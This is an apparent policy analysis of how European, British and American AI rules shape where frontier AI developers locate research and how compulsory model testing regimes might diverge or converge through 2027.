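A developer's duties under the AI Act depend on where it sells its model, so to escape them it would have to give up its European customers, not move its researchers. If three companies based in Paris, Zurich and San Francisco each did their research at home and sold similar models to a bank in Frankfurt, all three would have the same duties, and the Swiss and American companies would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that did its research in Paris but sold only in the United States would have almost none of these duties.

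The first premise is doubtful too, because the Act exempts most research before a release, although lawyers dispute the limits of that exemption.

Location matters more under some other laws. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, but it also covers whatever a company's European establishments do with personal data, including data about people elsewhere. A laboratory in Paris that trains a model on Americans' messages for an American product must therefore comply with the GDPR, while a laboratory doing the same work in Texas need not. Moving from Paris to London would make little difference, because Britain kept a version of the same law.

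Location also determines which data protection authority oversees a company. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary placed it under the Irish regulator and helped it escape an Italian fine. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) explains that to keep this arrangement, OpenAI must have its Irish office make real decisions about how the company processes personal data. That gives OpenAI a good reason to employ privacy lawyers and engineers in Dublin, but the people who design new models can work anywhere.

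Copyright law is national, so a company that copies books to train a model must normally follow the law of the country where the copying happens. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining" unless the owner has reserved that right. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that moved its training from Paris to London could face a stricter rule. Training in the United States might avoid both rules, but the AI Act still requires a copyright policy for any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. The relevant location is also mainly that of the servers, so a researcher in Paris can start a training run in Texas without moving there.

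Employment law depends on where people work. California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, whereas Britain enforces reasonable ones and Germany does so if the employer pays compensation. These differences matter to a laboratory that wants to hire from its rivals, but they are much older than AI policy and do not divide EU countries from non-EU ones.

Authorities can more easily inspect, fine and sue a company that has premises and money in their territory. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it, a claim OpenAI could hardly make because it has an office in Dublin. But a sales office creates this exposure just as a laboratory does, so a company that already has one gains little by keeping its researchers out of the EU.

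### Where the research sites are

A new "AI hub" can be a research laboratory, a sales and policy office or a data centre, and companies choose the location of each type differently. Even the word "lab" can mislead. OpenAI is building an "applied AI lab" in Dublin, but Stan describes it as a deployment unit where engineers help customers build on existing models.

London has the most research. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind now employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. In February 2026 OpenAI chose London as its largest research hub outside San Francisco, although it had only about 30 researchers there (Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026)). Its whole London staff, including sales, policy and customer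 support, is about 200, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Anthropic had more than 200 people in the city in April, including about 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026).

Zurich's sites are smaller but focus more narrowly on research. OpenAI started there in December 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to work on models that handle both images and text (Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*). Anthropic followed in early 2025 with what it called a small research-focused office. By November 2026 the office had about 20 people and Anthropic had rented space for about 150 (Blick's *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau*). The team works on developing Claude, according to Moneycab's *Presse*.

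Inside the EU, the newer American developers mostly have business offices. Anthropic (2025) described its planned Paris and Munich offices as centres for commercial growth, policy and partnerships, but said its European staff would include researchers. OpenAI tasked its Munich office with supporting businesses, developers and universities and working with German governments.

| City | Company | Type of site | Size and date | Origin or stated reason |
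|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Google DeepMind | Research | About 2,000 staff across the UK (February 2026) | Founded there in 2010 |
| London | OpenAI | Research and business | About 30 researchers (February 2026); about 200 staff in all (later in 2026); room for 544 from 2027 | Talent in machine learning and the sciences |
| London | Anthropic | Research and business | Over 200 staff, about 60 of them safety researchers (April 2026); room for about 800 planned | Talent, customers and institutions that take AI safety seriously |
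| Zurich | OpenAI | Research | 3 researchers at the start (December 2024) | Hired a team already living there |
| Zurich | Anthropic | Research | About 20 staff (November 2026); room for about 150 from 2027 | – |
| Zurich | Meta | Not specified | Leased 10,000 square metres (2025) | – |
| Paris | Meta | Research | Opened 2015 | – |
| Paris | Google DeepMind | Research | Opened 2018 | – |
| Paris | Mistral | Headquarters and research | Founded 2023 | Founders' home country |
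| Paris | Anthropic | Mainly business | Announced November 2025 | Large economy, many customers |
| Munich | Mistral | Research and customer projects | Opened September 2026 | Industry, universities and engineers |
| Munich | Anthropic | Mainly business | Announced November 2025 | Large economy, many customers |
| Munich | OpenAI | Mainly business | Announced 2025 | Customers and governments |
| Dublin | OpenAI | European headquarters, business and deployment | Over 120 staff in Ireland; 450 hires planned (October 2026) | – |
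| Dublin | Anthropic | Regional headquarters | In place by 2025 | – |

Few researchers are involved. The known figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in London and Zurich total just over 110 people, excluding any Anthropic researchers in London who don't work on safety. Anthropic alone has 5,000 employees worldwide. Both companies still do most of their research in the United States, so the question for them is mainly where in Europe to put a few teams, rather than whether Europe loses research.

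### Rival explanations for London and Zurich

The table shows that the two newest large American developers put most of their European research in cities outside the EU, and mostly sales, policy and support inside it. This seems to support the relocation argument, but London and Zurich already had the researchers, which could also explain the pattern.

DeepMind had been in London for more than a decade when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Britain was an EU member for most of that time. Rivals can now hire from among former DeepMind staff and the people who came to work near them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told City AM that the company had already hired from Google DeepMind and would offer "very competitive" pay.

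Zurich's pool of researchers comes from Google, which has had engineers there since 2004, and from ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university. Neil Houlsby, who leads Anthropic's Zurich office, previously worked for Google DeepMind in the city, as did the three people who started OpenAI's office there. Meta hired those three in June 2025. An office that depends on so few people is likely to open where they already live.

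Anthropic's spending also suggests that people matter more than other local costs. In the spring of 2026 it advertised research and engineering jobs in Zurich at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*, while the average AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 114,000. Its new office will cost an estimated 2 million francs a year for 150 places, or about 13,000 francs each, which is 2% to 5% of an advertised salary. Even a local rule that added 50,000 francs a year per researcher, a high figure for paperwork, would cost less than a modest difference in pay between two candidates.

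Regulation could have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic's choice of Zurich, since the AI Act was already in force when they made it. Paris also had experienced researchers. Meta had opened a laboratory there in 2015 and DeepMind in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and Mistral's three founders came from those two companies. Anthropic could have hired a research team from the same pool, and its decision to open a mainly commercial office in Paris instead is the best evidence in the table for the relocation argument. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic chose Zurich because it wanted Houlsby to lead its research there.

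The companies' own explanations are weak evidence, because an executive announcing new jobs beside a government minister is unlikely to criticise another country's laws. But companies do blame regulation when it suits them. According to RTÉ, OpenAI paused its main British data centre project because of high energy costs and an unfavourable regulatory environment, then announced its larger London office about a week later. These decisions are compatible because data centres and researchers have different needs. A data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and it can serve British users from another country. Researchers need colleagues, and OpenAI could not move London's researchers to Norway or Texas as easily as it could move an order of chips. Regulation may therefore affect where companies build data centres even if it has little effect on where they do research.

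Mistral's choices count against the argument too. It keeps its headquarters in Paris and opened its Munich site in the month after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The site will have research teams for physics and industrial AI, including work with BMW on simulating car crashes. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) cites German industry, good universities and engineers who like living near the Alps as the reasons for opening it. But Mistral has a particular reason to stay in Europe, since it sells itself as the European alternative and would lose much of that appeal by leaving.

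A company can also move its legal seat without moving its research. In September 2026, a fast-growing German AI start-up was spending millions to move its parent company out of the United States, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Such a move changes which courts and tax offices deal with the parent company.

### What studies of the GDPR measured

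Nobody has measured how the AI Act affects where laboratories do research, and its main duties for model developers are too recent for a good study. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR, which economists have studied mainly through its effects on start-up funding and the supply of mobile apps.

The best-known funding study, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, used records of venture capital deals (investments in young companies in return for shares) from January 2014 to April 2019. The economists compared the change in European deals after the GDPR with the change in American deals over the same period, so that a worldwide boom or slump would cancel out. The monthly number of deals for European ventures fell 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was about 31% for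 companies that depend more on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

The GDPR is a plausible cause because the effect was larger for companies that use more data. But a fall relative to America can exaggerate Europe's absolute loss. Suppose each had 100 deals a month, and investors then moved ten from Europe to America. Europe would have 90 and America 110, a gap of 20 deals, although Europe had lost only ten. The effects were also largest in the first six months, when investors knew least about how authorities would apply the law, so the long-term loss could be smaller.

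A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors led 20.63% fewer European deals per month after the GDPR, relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that result was not statistically significant. Investors tend to know their own region's laws better, which could explain why the Americans withdrew more.

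Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) revised the study under the same title and added a third comparison, between industries more and less exposed to data rules. This helps to exclude causes that affected all European start-ups in 2018. In the exposed European industries, they found a relative fall of 19.2% in funding rounds with American but no European investors. Some of that money may still have reached Europe through shared deals, since a round that gained a European partner would drop out of this count. In the earlier version, the probability that Americans and Europeans invested together rose by about 37%, but shared deals made up for only part of the decline.

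Jia and colleagues suggest that promising European start-ups may eventually leave in search of better financing, but they did not measure any such moves. A start-up that left for this reason would not be escaping the GDPR, which would still apply to its European users.

The gap in capital is also much older than the GDPR and much larger than its effect. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.7% of GDP a year in the United States and 0.2% in the EU. Even if the GDPR had cut all European venture investment by a fifth, which none of these studies found, reversing that cut would raise the European figure only to 0.25%.

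The largest reported effects are on apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

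The disappearances are hard to attribute to the GDPR, because Google was clearing outdated and poor-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and Apple's store had no comparable fall in its total. The drop in new apps is better evidence, since Janßen and colleagues found that new apps fell by about half on Apple's store as well. But the GDPR covers any developer with users in the EU, so the economists had few unaffected apps for comparison. Its reach also meant that a developer could not avoid the law just by moving out of the EU. The study is about how many apps developers made and offers no evidence that they moved.

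All this evidence concerns young companies, most of them far smaller than a frontier laboratory. An unclear rule may drive away the only investor interested in a start-up with eight employees, whereas OpenAI can pay lawyers to deal with it. If European regulation reduces frontier research in Europe, it probably does so mainly by making it harder for new companies to raise money. Europe would then have fewer laboratories in ten years than it would have had without the regulation, even if none of today's left.

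### How governments try to attract laboratories

European governments compete for AI companies while trying to regulate them. Ireland's state investment agency, IDA Ireland, supported OpenAI's expansion there, and the prime minister, Micheál Martin, called it a vote of confidence in the economy. Ireland collects much of its corporate tax from technology companies, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked the government not to steer EU digital policy during its presidency of the Council of the EU, Stan reports. Ireland has attracted headquarters, sales and support jobs more than frontier research.

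Britain has tried to attract researchers and a stock market listing. In April 2026, officials in its science and technology ministry drew up proposals for Anthropic, which had fallen out with the US government over limits on military uses of its models. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the proposals included a larger London office and a dual listing in London and the US, and that the Prime Minister's office supported the work. PYMNTS cites a person familiar with the talks who thought the dual listing unlikely.

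According to DIGIT, Anthropic announced the larger office about a week after reports of the plan. The announcement came before late May, when the officials had meant to present their proposals to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the planned meeting cannot have led to the decision. Earlier contacts may have helped, because Anthropic already had a partnership with the ministry. But finding an office for 800 people usually takes months, and the company's largest European team was already in London.

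AISI may be Britain's most useful attraction for AI laboratories. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, cited talent, customers and institutions that understand AI safety as reasons for expanding in London. A laboratory hiring safety researchers benefits from being in a city where the government employs many of them, even if the two sometimes compete for the same people. If so, a capable public supervisor could bring research to a country.

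Austria made the most ambitious offer. On 28 June 2026, while the US order against Anthropic's two newest models was still in force, the Austrian government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen. Pröll proposed that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

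The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out that the letter could have meant a subsidiary, an arrangement for storing data in Europe, a European shareholding or something looser. The proposal also fitted badly with the EU's support for Mistral, since it would have given a rival European capital and political backing.

The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls Austria's proposal unrealistic. It argues that Anthropic is a patriotic American company whose models the NSA reportedly uses, and that the Trump administration would probably retaliate if Anthropic tried to leave. The letter asked only for a review, which the Commission was unlikely to pursue.

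A European subsidiary would not have solved the problem that prompted the letter. Anthropic already had offices in Dublin, Paris, Munich and Milan when the order arrived, but Europeans still lost access to the models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so an Austrian researcher in a new Vienna laboratory could not have used them either. To remove the models from US control, Anthropic would have had to move its headquarters, its leading researchers and the model weights, and the US government could have used export controls to stop the weights from leaving. The government lifted the order two days after Austria released the letter.

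## How the European, American and British approaches could diverge or converge

Governments can differ over frontier AI in their aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, defending national security or helping the economy grow. They can also differ in their instruments, which range from binding laws to voluntary agreements and export controls, and in the work they ask developers to do. Differences in that work determine whether a company needs a separate safety process for Europe. Political leaders talk mostly about aims, so their speeches can make the transatlantic gap look wider than it is for the engineers who test models.

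### Different aims, similar tests

European and American aims for AI governance were far apart at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control". Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" but did not join the European initiative, which Norway and Finland led. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought Burnham should have joined, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Jones said Britain wants to stay aligned with Washington partly because AISI gets special access to American models.

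Six companies signed the White House Accord about a week after that speech. Like the EU's Code of Practice, it covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Under the accord, developers should also make sure their models don't break into other people's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Suppose a developer in Seattle has annual revenue of $8 billion, has signed the EU Code and has made the promises in the Accord. It has just finished a model that is unusually good at hacking. Its engineers build a copy of a company's computer network, have the model attack it ten times and count how often it takes over the whole network.

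They need to build that network only once. The company includes the results in the safety report it must send to the AI Office, and also uses them to show its outside auditor in the United States that it is monitoring cyber risk. AISI may run a similar test in London if the company agrees. The legal consequences of skipping the test differ, though. In the EU the company risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, or $240 million. In the United States it would break a promise, and in Britain it would break no AI law.

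The overlap is partial. The company must also look for harmful manipulation to satisfy the EU Code, and it cannot reuse the American government's classified cyber tests because it never sees them. But the approaches differ mostly in who can act on a bad result.

Published forecasts cover only a few of the events that will determine how these policies develop, so the four paths below are mostly inferences from events up to early December 2026.

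### The EU enforces while Washington and London rely on agreements

This path is closest to the present arrangement. It requires the Commission to take at least one case against a frontier developer to a binding decision, while the US and British governments continue to test models by agreement.

The American part looks likely while Trump is president. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't say what standards the auditors will apply. Britain's position is less fixed. Narayan, its AI minister, said in August that he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed a better way to keep the public safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But in the same interview he called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", and wanting to keep that access gives the government a reason not to upset the companies that grant it.

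The Manifold prediction market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* showed a 63% chance of a formal step against a frontier developer in 2026. Few people had bet on it, and its rules count a publicly announced request for information as enforcement. The Commission has already confirmed sending such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure does not indicate whether it will fine anyone.

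On this path, the Seattle developer would test the model itself, use outside evaluators and let American agencies examine it. AISI would probably test it too, unless the US government asked the company to wait. The AI Office could run its own evaluation once the company offered the model in Europe. Europeans would probably get the model on the same day as Americans or a few weeks later, because the AI Act does not require regulatory approval before a launch. The delay could be longer if the Commission had just punished a competitor for a poor risk assessment and the developer's lawyers wanted more evidence on file. The company would have to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, under a narrower definition, to California.

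The best objection to this path is that American policy is only partly voluntary. Three states, including California, have passed binding laws for frontier developers, and more may follow. Democrats won six more governorships in November and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. If they do, developers will have legal duties in the EU, California and New York, while the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments.

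### All three make testing compulsory

This path requires Congress to pass a testing law that survives a presidential veto, and the British government to introduce a frontier AI bill and get it through Parliament. A strong American law could go further than the EU's, which requires no official test before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a law on 30 November 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe its five parts:

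1. Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
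5. The government could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

States could adopt stricter rules, and companies that complied could still be sued for damage. Amodei opposes a general pause. His first, third and fourth proposals would apply inside the laboratory, where the AI Act exempts most research.

Other developers made similar appeals that day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September.

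#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that testing has fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a small company cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would take less than 0.1% of the Seattle developer's revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

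That argument depends on which companies the law covers. Anthropic's June proposal (Quartz, 2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, goes further in sparing small companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, is wary of the bill and explains that only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain licensed assessors. Other large developers would need a yearly audit. The start-up in the example would fall outside both rules.

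Sacks has a better argument about delay. In August he compared compulsory testing to a queue at the DMV, the American vehicle licensing office, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. If only three organisations are qualified to test models, a developer may wait months for an appointment, and a company with other products to sell can wait longer than a rival with only one product. The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog check every year whether there are enough assessors, which would reveal a shortage but not train more of them.

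Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) raises a different problem, the independence of the assessors. It repeats Sacks's complaint that METR, a likely evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It also objects that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more damage. Amodei answered the liability objection in November by proposing that companies remain liable even if they follow the new rules. Addressing the concern about independence requires a rule on conflicts of interest, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

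Critics who want stricter rules also suspect regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet reliably tell from tests how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's June proposal described how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure dangerous abilities.

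Amodei's proposals are therefore modest evidence for this path. They make it harder for opponents to argue that no company could accept compulsory tests, but an essay commits Anthropic to little. The company also plans to try out its own waiting period, but it would last only 14 days. Anthropic's support for a bill with all five parts would be much stronger evidence.

#### Votes in Washington and plans in London

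Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 members of the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 senators and up to 31 representatives beyond their own.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to cover AI that helps build its successors, and to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. The new text may please Democrats and safety groups but lose the bill the Republican support it needs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a vote in December 2026.

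In May, before the election, Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reported that Polymarket bettors gave a federal AI safety law a 13% chance by the end of the year. That deadline falls before the new Congress meets, so the odds are almost no guide to 2027 or 2028. More recently, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicted more hearings and demands for documents, but warned that many bills may not become law before the 2028 election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for agreement between the parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Public pressure could change the outlook, as 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

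In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked for a regulator that could demand evidence from developers and block releases, but the government has not promised a bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. It lacks government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it is unlikely to get much further.

Burnham has focused on an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. Trump is unlikely to sign anything that resembles global control. But if American and European testers adopted AISI's standards anyway, their tests would converge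 without any new law in Washington or London.

If all three governments made testing compulsory, a licensed assessor or a federal agency would examine the Seattle developer's model before release. A British regulator could ask for the results and demand more tests. Europeans might get the model at the same time as Americans, but everyone could wait longer than they do now. The 60-to-90-day pause would not itself delay the launch, because it only restricts using the model to build new ones. The developer would report incidents to authorities in all three places, probably under different definitions and deadlines.

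The best objection to this path is that Trump could veto such a law until January 2029. A disaster could lead enough Republicans to vote to override him, but a law written in a hurry might look quite different from Amodei's outline.

### The EU keeps its law but rarely uses it

The AI Act could stay as strict on paper as it is now while developers learn that breaking it has few consequences. This might happen because the AI Office lacks staff or because the Commission fears American tariffs, and either reason alone would be enough.

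The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has about 36 people. If ten developers each submitted four model reports a year, staff who did nothing else could spend about eleven months of one person's time on each report. But they must also run tests, follow up incidents and prepare evidence for court. If two formal cases took twelve people each, only twelve would be left for all the other work, or less than four months of one person's time per report. The Commission might then prefer private talks to formal cases, even if no official were worried about Washington.

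Trade pressure is harder to detect. Bloomberg reported that the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with the United States. A delay of a few weeks would prove nothing, but if the Commission had neither opened the proceedings nor explained the delay by the summer, the case that enforcement is light would be stronger.

The Seattle developer would run most of the same tests on this path, because it also has American duties and promises and wants its model to work safely. It would send the AI Office the usual report and might never receive a question about it. Europeans would get the model on or near its release date. The tests that only Europe requires would suffer most. A company that expected no questions about harmful manipulation could assign two people to that risk instead of ten, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

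The best objection to treating a lack of penalties as weakness is that supervision may be working in private. Officials might persuade a developer to fix its security in a meeting, for example, and never need to fine it. The Commission could show whether this is happening by publishing what its dialogues with developers have changed, with trade secrets removed. Light enforcement could also end quickly. If a model shut down a European hospital, the Commission would find it very difficult to justify still reviewing documents.

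### Washington decides who gets the strongest models

On the fourth path, European rules matter less because the US government decides first whether Europeans may use a model. This path assumes that American companies stay well ahead, that the US government keeps using its power over them, and that Europe cannot bargain for guaranteed access.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted them, it reserved the right to "reevaluate". In the same month the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

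By July the control had become more routine. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber abilities. Officials now approve the organisations in both under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House calls participation voluntary.

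This path especially suits the Seattle developer's model because it is so good at hacking. The National Security Agency would test the model first, and officials would then help decide which companies could use it. A bank in Frankfurt might be approved in the second month, while a power company in Poland might still be waiting a year later. Supplying the bank could count as placing the model on the EU market, and the developer would then have to give the AI Office its safety report. European law would still apply, but only after Washington had agreed to the sale, and AISI might have to wait as well.

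The best objection, from Reiners, is that Washington would hurt American companies by making foreign customers doubt them. The Trump administration accepted similar reasoning about chips in 2025, when it relaxed controls on sales to China for fear of losing the market to Huawei. The risk of losing European customers to Chinese models should discourage Washington from blocking ordinary chatbots and coding tools, which earn most of the money. The objection is less persuasive for a model that can attack power grids, because few customers would be allowed to buy it anyway and the lost sales would be small compared with the danger officials see.

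### Signs that would tell the paths apart

| Path | Events that would make it likelier | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces, others rely on agreements | The Commission opens proceedings and orders a developer to change its testing or security | Congress or the British Parliament passes a compulsory testing law |
| Compulsory testing in all three | Republican senators back a revised FRONTIER Act, and the next King's Speech includes a frontier AI bill | Trump vetoes a testing law and Congress fails to override him |
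| EU law with light enforcement | The EU's 2027 budget leaves out the 38 extra posts, and incident reports lead to no visible action | The AI Office evaluates a frontier model and acts on the result despite a tariff threat |
| Washington controls access | The US government restricts another model by nationality or keeps European partners off approved lists | Washington gives European users a binding guarantee of access |

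Some likely events would fit more than one path. If OpenAI and Anthropic settled with the Commission, public, binding commitments that were specific enough to check would count as enforcement, while a vague promise to improve containment would look more like a way to avoid a difficult case. A new American restriction could follow a real security problem and end within three weeks, as the June order did, so how long it lasted and the reasons given for it would matter more than the order itself.

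Full compulsory testing looks the least likely by the end of 2027, since it needs both a US law, which Trump could veto, and a British bill, which nobody in government has promised. The first and fourth paths could easily happen together. The Seattle developer might release a weaker version of its model to everyone in Europe, answer the AI Office's questions about it and pay a fine if the answers were unsatisfactory. In the same month, it might be waiting for US officials to say whether it could give the full model to a hospital in Vienna.
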